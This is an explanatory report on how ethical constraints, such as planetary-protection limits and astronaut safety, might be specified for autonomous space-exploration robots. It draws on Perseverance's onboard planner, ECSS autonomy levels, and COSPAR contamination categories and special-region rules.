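# International standards for programming ethical constraints into space-exploration AI systems

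## What exploration robots decide without Earth

Exploration robots are the uncrewed rovers, landers, orbiters and probes that space agencies and companies send beyond Earth, together with the robots that work beside astronauts there. Their software increasingly makes decisions when nobody on Earth can intervene. Most of these decisions concern efficiency or the robot's survival, but some affect things that people want to protect for moral reasons, such as a patch of Mars where microbes from Earth might multiply, or an astronaut within reach of a robot arm. An ethical constraint is a limit on what a robot may do, or a duty to act, that protects such things and not only the success of the mission. Any international standard for programming these constraints would have to fit how the robots already work.

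### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and reach the Moon in 1.3 seconds. That delay is short enough for a person to steer a rover remotely, as Soviet crews did with the two Lunokhod rovers in the early 1970s. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a signal takes an average of 12.5 minutes to arrive. The delay ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes as the planets move. In December 2025, when NASA's Perseverance rover followed a route that an AI model had planned on Earth, Mars was 362 million kilometres away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and a signal took about 20 minutes. Saturn is between 1.2 and 1.7 billion kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes roughly 70 to 90 minutes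 each way, and an operator waits two to three hours to see the first effect of a command.

*Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* (Casasco, 2026) gives the European Space Agency's (ESA) working rule that a spacecraft needs autonomy when the control loop through Earth is slower than the thing it has to control. A landing on Mars lasts about seven minutes, so on most dates it is over before Earth receives the signal that it has begun. ESA's planned Ramses mission to the asteroid Apophis will have to navigate by itself one week after arrival, because it must correct its course too often for people on the ground to take part.

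Contact is also intermittent. A rover's antenna has to face Earth or a passing orbiter, and about every 26 months the Sun gets between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for about two weeks. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2025), which writes the engineering standards for European space projects, requires a spacecraft to continue normal operations without the ground for a set number of days, typically ten plus the length of the longest such solar blackout for deep-space missions. The amount of data a spacecraft can send back is also limited. Stahl (2025), in *Exploration on autopilot*, notes that one instrument on a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might collect 40 times more data in a minute than the lander could send home in its lifetime.

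Stahl wrote in March 2025 that every active mission still relied on human control. People on Earth choose the goals and usually the activities, and the onboard software decides what to do between sets of instructions.

### How the control software is layered

Perseverance is a good example of the usual arrangement because its engineers have described it in detail. For more than two years after landing, the rover followed a timetable that the ground team had fixed in advance. According to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026), the mission handed scheduling to software on the rover on 5 October 2023. The operators now send a list of mandatory and optional activities, the dependencies between them, and limits such as the minimum battery charge.

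A planner, the software that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, sits at the top. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes how it schedules activities one at a time. For each activity, the planner starts with all the start times that the operators allow. It projects battery charge, power draw and other resources over the day, removes every start time that would break a limit, and places the activity in a good remaining slot. It never moves an activity that it has already placed. It may therefore miss a better schedule, but the simpler method suits the rover's 133-megahertz processor, which some 90 tasks share. A scheduling round takes six seconds on average.

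Six seconds is too slow for starting and stopping activities on time, so a separate program, called the executive, carries out the schedule. On Perseverance, it runs about once a second and can adjust the schedule within limits. It can start the next activity early if an observation ends ahead of time, delay an activity until conditions are right, or cancel one that has been delayed too long. Only larger surprises go back to the planner.

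Neither program controls the hardware directly. The executive starts the same sort of command sequences that operators have always used, and low-level controllers turn these into heat and motion, with the motor control running 64 times a second. Beneath these layers, fault-protection monitors compare power draw, battery charge, temperatures and software health with set limits. They apply to the planner's choices just as they apply to a mistaken command from a human. The planner also cannot change the times at which the rover communicates with Earth. Every monitor that Gaines names protects the rover. A limit that protects Mars would need a different kind of measurement, because a microbial habitat has no equivalent of a battery's voltmeter.

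The planner's record so far is good. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 it had run 384 plans over 656 Martian days, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method. According to Gaines, in the first year the team traced five anomalies to flaws in the planner's code and lost two activities.

### Rules that people write and behaviour that software learns

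Programmers wrote the planner's rules, and no part of it learned from data, though its makers and newspapers call it artificial intelligence. An engineer can trace why an activity was scheduled for 14:10 back to a line of code and a number. Chien's team could also prove that the scheduler always finishes, by showing that each of its parts works on a bounded input.

To build a learned component, developers choose a general mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable values, show it examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the values until the outputs match the examples. The result may recognise a boulder better than any rule a person could write, even though no line in it defines a boulder. Casasco stresses on a slide that autonomy is not the same as machine learning. A spacecraft can be highly autonomous using only hand-written rules, and one that decides almost nothing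 can still contain a learned component.

Engineers can derive guarantees of stability for traditional guidance software from the mathematical models it is based on. In 2025, an ESA project completed a neural network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a single camera. Casasco's figures for this network are statistical, with more than 99% valid solutions in standard scenarios. He calls verifying such components a hard problem, expects the breakthroughs to come first from cars and civil aviation, and recommends combining learned parts with existing methods rather than replacing those methods.

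The difference is likely to matter a good deal for ethical constraints. A programmer can write down the rule "Do not enter this area of the map", but to follow "Do not disturb anything that might be alive", the robot has to recognise what might be alive. It would probably need a learned component for that, which would sometimes be wrong.

### Four levels of autonomy

ECSS sorts the execution of normal mission operations into four levels, E1 to E4. It does not assign missions to these levels, so the examples in the table are interpretations. The examples for E2 and E3 are driving modes that *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes in its account of Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater.

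| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | A real function |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under real-time control from the ground, with limited on-board capability for safety | Recovery from safe mode, the minimal state in which a spacecraft stops its planned work, protects itself and waits for commands |
| E2 | By following operations that the ground has planned and stored on board | "Unguarded" driving, in which the rover follows a path from Earth exactly |
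| E3 | By adapting its operations to events | "Guarded" driving, in which the rover follows the path but stops if its cameras detect an obstacle |
| E4 | By re-planning on board to reach goals | Perseverance's planner, which rebuilds the schedule when an activity fails or overruns |

The ECSS autonomy levels fit exploration robots only loosely at the lowest and highest ends of the scale. ECSS requires recovery from safe mode to take place under ground control, but at Mars "real time" can mean waiting up to three-quarters of an hour for a reply. The goals in the E4 example are also modest. Nobody has yet told a rover to look for signs of life and left it to decide the rest. Operators still choose the activities, and the planner decides when to do them and whether there is enough energy for the optional ones.

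Autonomy levels apply to individual functions, so one rover can work at both E2 and E4 in a single day. The levels measure only how much the machine decides for itself. Changing a heater's start time is an E4 decision with no moral weight, while an E2 command to drill in the wrong place could carry organisms from Earth to a place where they might survive. A standard that scaled its ethical requirements by autonomy level alone would miss the risk from drilling.

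### What robots decide today

Choosing a route is the most familiar decision. In Perseverance's full avoidance mode, software builds a terrain map from pairs of camera images and steers round hazards it detects and keep-out zones that human planners have mapped in advance. By December 2025 the rover had covered nearly 32 of its 42 kilometres in this mode. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one Martian day, and chose its own way for 403 of them. Maimone and colleagues report that over 90% of all driving was autonomous, but in their breakdown by mode, the rover could pick a path round an obstacle in 75% of the driving. The 75% figure is the better measure of how much driving involved decisions by the rover.

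A robot can stay out of a keep-out zone only as reliably as it can estimate its own position. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* explains that the error in that estimate grows with every metre of autonomous driving. Until recently, people on Earth had to correct the error. On 2 February 2026, Perseverance corrected it without their help for the first time on a working drive, by matching five pairs of images to a map made from orbit. The calculation ran on a commercial processor whose memory has begun to fail, so the software repeats it and accepts an answer only when two runs agree, nominally to within 10 centimetres. The first run that day failed, and the next two agreed.

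Rovers also pick scientific targets. Starting with Opportunity, NASA's Mars rovers have carried software that searches wide-angle images and selects spots for closer study. On Perseverance, a program called AEGIS does this for SuperCam, an instrument whose laser can vaporise tiny spots of rock. The damage is trivial and the scientists want it, but the software selects the rock and the instrument may then alter it before any person has seen the choice.

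The newest example is ESA's Hera, which is studying the asteroid pair Didymos and Dimorphos. The spacecraft has fired its thrusters to change course without supervision from the ground, a first for a European deep-space mission according to ESA's *Deep space first*. In late November 2026 it was 193.5 million kilometres away, a distance that radio signals take almost 11 minutes to cross. ESA had planned to switch on the fully autonomous mode only towards the end of the mission. It did so at the start of operations around the asteroids, after tests just after launch and during a flyby of Mars, says GMV, which led the work on the navigation system and so is not a disinterested source. The change matters for drafting limits because a robot may have more freedom on arrival than its designers had in mind at launch.

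Choosing which data to send to Earth may turn out to be the most delicate task. Stahl writes that ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, which will look for organic compounds on Mars, and NASA's Dragonfly, bound for Saturn's moon Titan, will use AI to summarise measurements and choose which to send home. Both are due to launch in 2028. If the software ranks a faint trace of life too low, people may never learn that the instrument recorded it.

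### Kinds of rule

Rules for such machines vary widely in how binding they are. A treaty, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, legally binds the states that join it. A non-binding guideline describes agreed good practice that states may legally ignore. Examples are the 21 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities that the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adopted in 2019. A technical standard is a published document of requirements or guidance that binds only when a law, licence or contract adopts it. Even then, under the operability standard from ECSS (2025), the source of the four levels, each mission is expected to select and adapt the requirements it needs. An agency requirement, such as NASA's rules against biological contamination, binds the agency's own projects and, through contracts, its suppliers.

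None of these forms was designed for a machine's moral choices, and whether any of them could serve depends on three questions. Can people write a moral limit precisely enough for control software to apply it, and then verify that the software follows it? Who could set and enforce such limits for missions from many countries and companies? And what should happen to the limits when the robot loses contact with Earth?

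## What makes a constraint ethical

A constraint is ethical if at least part of the reason for it is moral. Engineers can seldom tell this from the wording of the rule alone. A mission team might tell a rover "Do not enter this area" because the sand there is soft and the wheels would sink, because a treaty requires the team's government to prevent contamination, or because the area could hold living things that the rover would harm. The code could be identical in each case.

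The reason for a rule determines when people may drop it. A team can waive a rule against driving on soft sand whenever it is willing to risk the rover, and near the end of a mission the rover may have little value left. Contaminating a habitat is no more acceptable at the end of a mission than it was earlier.

### Safety, mission rules, law and goals

Ethical constraints overlap most with safety requirements, partly because engineers use the word "safety" in two ways. Owens, Herring and colleagues (2008), in *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission*, use it broadly for reducing the risk of mission failure. A minimum battery charge is a safety requirement in that sense, but it has no moral content. The other meaning is preventing harm, which is an ethical concern. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*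 (2022) calls safety a subset of ethics, because avoiding harm is one moral concern among several. For example, a rule for sharing a landing site fairly would be an ethical constraint even if nobody could get hurt.

A legal duty binds because a state has accepted or enacted it, but the moral reason for a constraint can exist before any law requires it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that NASA's policies met the country's treaty obligations on contamination for government missions, but that Congress had not given any agency jurisdiction over private missions. A company's rover could therefore do the same damage as NASA's, and no regulator would have the authority to stop it.

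When a robot has a goal to maximise, such as scientific return, more is always better. A constraint instead sets a limit, and the robot gains nothing by staying further inside it than required.

Moral and practical reasons are hard to separate where science is concerned. Milligan (2018), in *Basic Methodology for Space Ethics*, points out that rules against contamination may seem merely prudent, since they exist mainly to keep the search for life reliable, but that science is itself a social good. A workable division is to treat a mission's own data as a mission goal, and to recognize a moral reason to protect evidence that other scientists and later generations will need.

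### Prohibitions, duties and weighted costs

Many of the constraints that researchers have tried to program are prohibitions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, explains that prohibitions are appealing because designers can be mathematically certain that a robot will never reach a forbidden state if its software checks each proposed action against a statement of what must not happen. That certainty depends on the accuracy of the software's model of the world, including the rover's estimate of its own position.

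A duty to act requires someone to bring about a result. NASA carried out such a duty in 2003, when it steered its Galileo orbiter into Jupiter so that the spacecraft could never hit Europa, a moon with an ocean under its ice. Engineers can write duties as conditional rules. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of hazard analysis, gives the example that if two aircraft come too close, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

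The condition matters because without it a duty has no limit. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The philosopher James Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that this could oblige robots to roam the world preventing accidents. A robot that works beside astronauts needs a narrower duty, such as "If a suit alarm sounds within 50 metres, stop work and clear the path to the airlock."

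Prohibitions are also easier to combine than duties, because two duties may require a rover to be in two places at once. A parked rover usually breaks no prohibitions, so it still has a permitted option however many its designers add. An orbiter, however, may have no safe way to do nothing, because its orbit can decay until it crashes.

Designers can treat a limit as a hard constraint, which no expected benefit may outweigh, or as a weighted cost, which the planner trades against benefits. Let V(a) be the scientific value of a plan a, and H(a) the harm to expect from it. With a weighted cost, the planner picks the plan with the highest

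V(a) − w × H(a),

where w is a number that people have chosen. With a hard constraint, it first discards every plan for which H(a) exceeds a limit L, and then picks the plan with the highest V(a) from the rest. If entering a protected area costs 1,000 points, a rock worth 1,200 points will send the rover in. Under a hard constraint, the value of the rock makes no difference.

Nallur describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave a small humanoid robot a version of Asimov's laws as weighted penalties. Every few seconds, a "consequence engine" predicted the results of the robot's planned actions and penalized harm to a human most and damage to the robot least. Nallur considers the design extremely fragile, since a single typing error could reverse the robot's priorities. This is a reason to use hard constraints for whatever matters most, although a mistyped limit would also be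 dangerous.

Hard constraints are also difficult to set, because almost every action has some chance of doing harm. A limit of zero would keep every spacecraft on the ground. People can instead cap the probability. NASA required the chance that its Europa Clipper mission would contaminate a body of liquid water to be below 1 in 10,000, according to Astrobiology's *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024). Choosing the cap is still a trade-off between exploration and protection, but people make it once, before launch, and the cap stays fixed even if the spacecraft later finds a rock worth studying.

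### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A standard also has to settle how much moral reasoning to require of the robot. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006), Moor divided machines into four kinds. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design and responds automatically in fixed situations. Moor's examples include cockpit alarms that warn of nearby ground and cash machines that check the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can process moral information about many situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

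A rover with a keep-out zone on its map is an implicit ethical agent if the zone protects a possible habitat, even if the map doesn't record why the zone exists. The same rover would be an explicit ethical agent if its software could weigh protecting the habitat against helping an injured astronaut and reach a decision that no programmer had stored. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor accepted that the difference may sometimes be one of degree. A planner that ranks several protected things and chooses the least bad violation falls between the two.

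There is a good case for starting with implicit agents in exploration robots. Moor thought that building only implicit agents was "to be content with too little", because robots would need more ethical ability as they became more autonomous. But Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits a given domain, or on how to check objectively that a machine has implemented one. Testers can at least check whether a rover stays out of a mapped area. Fixed rules require designers to foresee the situations in which they apply, and Mars will produce some that the designers did not foresee. A rover can often stop and wait for instructions when this happens, which rarely causes anything worse than a delay, but a robot working near people may not have that option.

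### What the constraints might protect

Engineers have already drawn up lists of this kind. Owens and colleagues, a team from MIT and JPL, began their analysis of a hypothetical mission to an icy moon by listing the losses they would not accept: harm to people or their property, on Earth or off it; loss of the mission's scientific data; and the death or mutation, caused by organisms from Earth, of any life forms on the planet's moons, "if they exist". Sivula, Puumala and Palmroth (2026), in *Space Research Ethics*, add heritage and the space environment to the matters that call for ethical review. The constraints in the table are illustrations rather than existing rules.

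| What the limit protects | A possible constraint | What people would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts | Stop the arm when a person is within reach | How much risk an astronaut may agree to |
| Other operators | Do not blow dust onto another mission's equipment | How near is too near |
| Scientific evidence | Do not bring organisms from Earth into a place where scientists may look for life | How long the evidence needs protection |
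| Heritage sites | Do not drive over the first human footprints on the Moon | Which objects are heritage and which are litter |
| Possible extraterrestrial life | Do not drill where organisms might live | Whether microbes matter in themselves |
| Landscapes | Leave some valleys without tracks | Whether a lifeless place can matter in itself |

Sivula and colleagues mention proposals to treat the Soviet Mars 2 lander and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter as heritage rather than litter, and note that states could easily politicise the choice.

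### Microbes and lifeless places

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific body, maintains the international policy against forward contamination, the transfer of organisms from Earth to another world. According to Sivula and colleagues, COSPAR judges missions mainly by the value of the search for life, so following its policy is an ethical minimum. If science were the only reason for protecting Martian microbes, the protection could end once scientists had learned what they wanted to know.

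Biocentrist philosophers argue that moral concern should extend beyond beings that can feel. They hold that every organism has a good of its own. Conditions can be better or worse for a bacterium whether or not anyone cares, so people can wrong it by destroying it without a sufficient reason. Critics usually reply that nothing can matter to a thing that feels nothing. A candle flame also needs certain conditions to keep going, and nobody owes it anything. Ordinary behaviour also counts against strong forms of biocentrism, since people kill vast numbers of bacteria whenever they disinfect a kitchen and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

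A more plausible position is that value belongs to the population or the kind of life rather than to each cell. If Martian microbes had arisen independently, they would be the only known life unrelated to our own, and destroying them would end a history that might be billions of years long. Under this position, a rover could kill some cells while taking a sample but could not release an Earth organism that might displace the whole population.

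American Scientist's *Infecting Other Worlds* offers a more permissive test, the "natural contamination standard". Meteorite impacts throw rocks from planet to planet, possibly with living cells inside. The essay argues that exploration does no harm as long as people are much less likely than nature to infect another world. But a natural process does not by itself permit people to do the same thing. Natural rockfalls, for example, don't justify pushing rocks onto a hiking trail. The better defence is that a small human addition to frequent natural transfers would hardly change the outcome. This defence depends on good estimates of natural transfer, however, and the essay concedes that for Europa the test might be nearly as strict as a ban.

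Lifeless places are a harder case. Sivula and colleagues report that many philosophers value wilderness because people have not shaped it, and that people on Earth already protect some geological sites for their own sake. Marks on the Moon can also last for millions of years. The objection to protecting lifeless places for their own sake is that damage to a lifeless valley is not bad for the valley or for anything living there, so any loss must be a loss to people. Milligan shows that a loss to people can still be a reason for protection, since there is only one Moon and one Mars, and later generations may want to experience a wilderness there. Milligan also discusses Charles Cockell's proposal for planetary parks, which would protect areas from use without necessarily excluding all human activity, but considers the parks far from feasible or worthwhile.

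The case for protecting a living population seems much stronger than the case for protecting bare rock for its own sake. Every landing disturbs a natural surface, so a hard constraint against all disturbance would end exploration on the ground. Protecting only some areas would avoid that problem, whatever the reason for protecting them.

### The argument that it is only safety

An engineer might accept all this and still doubt that a standard needs a separate category for ethics. The argument runs as follows:

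1. Engineers can write every ethical constraint as a hazard that the robot must avoid.
2. Hazard analysis already deals with hazards.
3. Therefore, no separate ethics is necessary.

Ethical constraints can largely be written in terms of hazards. The *STPA Handbook* defines a loss as involving "something of value to stakeholders", which can include pollution or a damaged reputation as well as death. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions, and the engineer negates it to get a constraint. For example, the hazard "The rover carries live organisms into a habitat" becomes the constraint "The rover must not carry live organisms into a habitat." Other researchers have applied similar methods to less physical losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) includes the loss of justice and privacy, *E-LENS* (2025) includes the loss of fairness, and *EHAZOP* (2024)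 adapts an older safety method to the ethical hazards of a robot that assists people at home.

Hazard analysis cannot cover every ethical objection. The handbook does not allow a hazard to be a state that the system needs to be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" cannot be a hazard, because preventing it would defeat the purpose of building aircraft. Similarly, someone who thinks it wrong to leave any wheel tracks in an untouched valley is objecting to the driving itself, so the hazard analysis of a rover built to explore that valley cannot include that objection. People would have to answer it when deciding whether to send the rover.

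Hazard analysis deals with hazards imperfectly. STPA, the handbook's method, covers duties as well as prohibitions, because analysts consider what happens if a necessary action is missing, mistimed or cut short. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced team using the older HAZOP method made 436 recommendations but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson helped to create STPA and is arguing for it, but the example shows that even experts can overlook a hazard in a plant they can inspect. Any Martian microbes would be harder to plan for, because nobody has seen one. Owens and colleagues also leave engineers to judge when a design is safe enough.

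More importantly, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Before STPA begins, stakeholders have to name the losses it should prevent. They can rank those losses, and the handbook advises them to record any they exclude. Ladkin, discussing Leveson's earlier definitions, explains that systems science leaves us to specify what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* recommends listing four to six losses and never more than ten. A team that has to shorten its list might drop either the heritage sites or the native microbes, and no calculation can determine which one it should drop. The level of risk that people will tolerate is also an input, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that public perception may lower that level for autonomous machines.

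The choice of stakeholders matters too. The handbook's examples are users, producers, customers and operators. Future scientists and any microbes on Mars cannot represent themselves, so someone taking part has to decide whether to speak for them.

Safety engineers could rank deaths above broken equipment without consulting philosophers because nearly everyone agreed with that ranking. Nobody has established comparable agreement on how to rank alien microbes against scientific evidence. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that ethical constraints need few new engineering methods. A standard could use ordinary hazard analysis and require each project to publish which losses it listed, how it ranked them, what it excluded and who made these choices. Some technical standards already prescribe ways of finding out what stakeholders value.

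### Disagreement between states and cultures

Publishing the choices would not make people agree on them. An international standard that picked one ranking might impose the values of the states that wrote it, while one that left every choice open might require nothing. Aganaba and others write in a 2025 *Nature* article, quoted by Sivula and colleagues, that many poorer countries, small states and Indigenous nations are missing from debates about space. Agreement among the main spacefaring powers would therefore be weak evidence of a shared human view.

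People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. A scientist who wants uncontaminated evidence, a biocentrist and someone who regards Mars as a common inheritance can all support keeping an unsterilized drill out of a possible habitat. A narrow core of shared rules might cover injury to astronauts, damage to other operators' equipment and the contamination of places where life could exist. States could add their own protections for landscapes or heritage.

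The Antarctic Treaty system suggests that the core could be a little wider. *Environmental Ethics for Astrobiological Exploration* (Cowing, 2026) describes a presentation to COSPAR's 2026 assembly on lessons from Antarctica. The treaty's Environmental Protocol requires states to protect scientific, wilderness and heritage values, and the intrinsic value of the Antarctic environment. The treaty system also developed an international code of conduct for sampling lakes sealed beneath the ice, which resemble the oceans of icy moons. States with very different cultures have therefore accepted even intrinsic value in a legal text. The precedent has limits because the protocol also bans mining, which several states and companies want to do on the Moon.

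Agreement on a rule becomes less stable when the reasons for it start to support different actions. This can happen when the same action no longer protects both life and scientific evidence.

### A sample beyond possibly living ground

Suppose a rover has left a sealed rock sample on a slope that is about to collapse. The sample contains the best evidence so far of ancient life on Mars. The only route that would get the rover back to the sample in time crosses damp ground where microbes might live today, and nobody on Earth can respond before the collapse.

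Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the ground holds life, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the crossing would seriously harm any such life. The overall chance of harm is then 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but a real team would also have to rely partly on guesses. Consider a planner that weighs expected harm against the value of the sample. If people had rated the harm as 10,000 times worse than losing the sample, the expected harm would equal the loss of a tenth of a sample, and the planner would send the rover across. If they had rated it a million times worse, the expected harm would equal the loss of ten samples, and the rover would stay where it was. A hard cap of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of harm would permit the crossing, while a hard keep-out zone would forbid it. Whether the rover crosses therefore depends on choices people made before launch, and two hard constraints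 with the same purpose can give opposite results.

If the sample were only a mission goal, a hard constraint protecting the habitat would override it by definition. But the sample is also evidence that all of humanity might want, so there is arguably a duty to save it. Both losses would be permanent, so irreversibility does not decide between them. However, contamination could spread through a whole habitat, while the collapse would destroy one sample from a planet where scientists may find others. The rover would also cause the contamination, whereas it would only fail to prevent the collapse. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, although consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, disagree.

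The rover should probably stay out unless people have already surveyed the ground and approved a crossing, even though this could mean leaving behind a rock more important than any yet collected. Someone who values microbes only for what science can learn from them could reasonably choose differently. They would see both losses as losses of knowledge, and might accept a small risk to the microbes to collect the rock.

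If an injured astronaut were on the slope instead of the sample, most people would probably want the rover to cross. This would mean that a duty to save a life ranks above the limit on contamination. Scientific benefits still would not, so the limit would be more than a weighted cost. Designers would have to write that ranking into the software before launch, because an implicit ethical agent could not work it out on the slope.

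## From treaty duty to a rule the robot can check

Ranking a rover's ethical constraints is useful only if its software can determine where protected ground begins, and no treaty defines that boundary. For contamination, people have turned a phrase in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty into temperatures, spore counts and mapped zones. At each step, someone had to decide something the previous text had left open.

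### "Harmful contamination"

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The National Academies explain that ratification made the treaty part of US law. But a programmer cannot turn "harmful contamination" into a rule a robot can check, because the treaty does not define contamination, specify what it must harm, or set an acceptable level of risk. Gupta and Agasti (2022) argue in *The Curious Case of Article IX and Outer Space Environment* that neither the treaty nor any other source defines the phrase.

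On a narrow reading, contamination is harmful when it spoils the scientific search for life. Williamson (2010), in *A Pragmatic Approach to the "Harmful Contamination" Concept*, wanted to extend the term "harmful contamination" beyond planetary protection, which deals with biological contamination. On a reading that broad, wheel tracks across a rare landform might count as harmful contamination.

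Engineers work with the narrow reading because COSPAR adopted it. The two objectives of the policy now in force, COSPAR (2026), are to keep missions from compromising the scientific study of chemical evolution and the origin of life, and to protect Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. COSPAR states that the policy protects neither other worlds for their own sake nor cultural heritage sites. This excludes the biocentrist's concern for microbes and the case for untouched valleys at the first step from treaty to code. The policy is voluntary, so a state could in principle meet its treaty duty in some other way.

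### Mission categories and spore counts

COSPAR sorts missions into five categories by destination and type. Category I covers missions to places of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io. Category II covers missions to places that are of interest but where the chance of harmful contamination is remote, such as the Moon and Venus. Mars flybys and orbiters fall into Category III and landers into Category IV, because Mars may have places where organisms from Earth could multiply. Any mission that brings samples back to Earth also falls into Category V.

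People settle the category before launch, and the robot never has to work it out. For Mars landers, COSPAR divides Category IV into three.

| Category | Mission | Limit on bacterial spores |
|---|---|---|
| IVa | Lander without instruments for finding living organisms | 300,000 on surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre, and 500,000 in total |
| IVb | Lander that looks for living organisms | As IVa, plus no more than 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander or of the parts that handle samples, unless the experiments call for a different level |
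| IVc | Mission that investigates a special region | As IVa, plus no more than 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander; if it drives or drills its way in, sterilizing only the parts that touch the region is enough |

If a team sterilizes only some parts, it must also keep them from picking up microbes again.

A "spore" here is whatever a particular laboratory test detects. Technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, keep it on a standard nutrient gel at 32°C for 72 hours, and count what grows. NASA's Viking programme chose bacterial spores as the indicator in the 1960s because they are hardy. The test gives a clear number, but it misses any microbe that does not grow on that gel.

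The figure of 30 spores assumes that the team first meets the IVa surface limit of 300,000 and then applies a treatment, such as dry heat, that cuts the number of living organisms by a factor of at least 10,000. The team verifies the result from the count before treatment and the known strength of the treatment, rather than by counting spores on the finished rover.

For the control software, the category works as a permission. A IVa rover has not met the cleanliness conditions for entering a special region, so it must stay out. A IVc rover with a sterile drill and ordinary wheels may put the drill into the region but not the wheels, so the constraint has to apply to each part separately rather than to the rover as a whole.

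### Special regions

COSPAR defines a special region as one where organisms from Earth are likely to replicate, or one that scientists judge to have a high potential for existing Martian life. So far, nobody has identified a region that meets the second criterion.

The first ground has numerical limits. An organism from Earth needs a temperature of at least −28°C and a water activity of at least 0.5 at the same time. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water, so pure water has a value of 1 and honey roughly 0.6. Requiring both conditions at once matters a great deal on Mars, where the air is most humid on nights far too cold for growth and driest when the ground is warm. Both limits include a margin below the lowest values reported for life on Earth. A spacecraft can also create a special region, for instance by melting ice with a heat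 source, and COSPAR assesses such cases one by one.

These limits are simple to code, but the robot usually lacks the readings needed to check them. A rover can measure the temperature and humidity of the air around its mast, while the limits apply to a microbe's immediate surroundings, which may be a film of brine under the soil or on a slope the rover has never visited. Scientists therefore have to infer special regions from visible features, such as dark streaks in images from orbit.

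### Revisions from 2024 to 2026

COSPAR approved a new version of the policy in March 2024. It improved the structure and wording but did not change the substance of the guidelines, according to ESA's *New Restructured COSPAR Policy on Planetary Protection Recently Published*. COSPAR approved the version now in force on 7 November 2025 and published it in January 2026. This version kept the Mars limits and rewrote the rules for icy worlds such as Europa and Titan.

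New science changed the test for icy worlds. The old rules treated liquid water as the sign of danger, but the new ones use temperature, because some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40°C yet have water activity too low for anything to live in them. A probe programmed with the old test would avoid such a brine, while one with the new test would ignore it. The new rules do not apply to missions already on their way or in advanced development, so two probes at the same moon could properly follow different rules.

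The rules for Mars may change next. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 COSPAR's expert panel backed a second way to comply. Instead of meeting the fixed spore limits, a mission could model how contamination might happen and show that its probability over 50 years is no more than 1 in 10,000. The proposal then went to COSPAR's Bureau for final approval.

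At the same time, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman ordered an immediate return to the 1-in-10,000 limit as a baseline and asked for recommendations on all of NASA's planetary protection requirements by December 2026 (Cowing, 2026, *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*). Missions that look for life keep their existing rules. A team of specialists in microbiology, risk modelling, law and other fields then met in Cleveland to reassess the Mars requirements. In late October, the team expected to report to Isaacman within weeks (Cowing, 2026, *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*).

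Isaacman also writes that COSPAR chose the 1-in-10,000 figure in the 1960s simply because of what dry-heat sterilization could achieve at the time. If he is right, nobody derived the number that now serves as a moral limit from how much harm would be acceptable, though that does not make it a bad limit.

His directive is also ambiguous. He writes that NASA's objective is to "further reduce this threshold". Lowering a maximum probability would make the rule stricter, but one aim of the directive is to let NASA explore faster, and he counts the gradual tightening of the rules among the things that need modernizing. An engineer entering the new value couldn't tell from the directive whether to lower or raise it.

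Even COSPAR's more careful text is unclear about when the 50-year period of protection for Mars begins. One passage starts it at launch, and another lets planners assume that it runs for at least 50 years after arrival. The difference is only the length of the journey, but software needs a single date to apply the rule.

### From agency requirement to map

COSPAR lets each mission's engineers decide how to comply, and expects a national or international authority to certify the result. Space agencies turn its guidelines into requirements for their own projects. NASA checks compliance through plans, documents and mission reviews, according to National Academies slides on missions to the Moon. The European planetary protection standard, ECSS (2019), assigns separate responsibilities to the customer and the supplier and has a separate section on Martian special regions.

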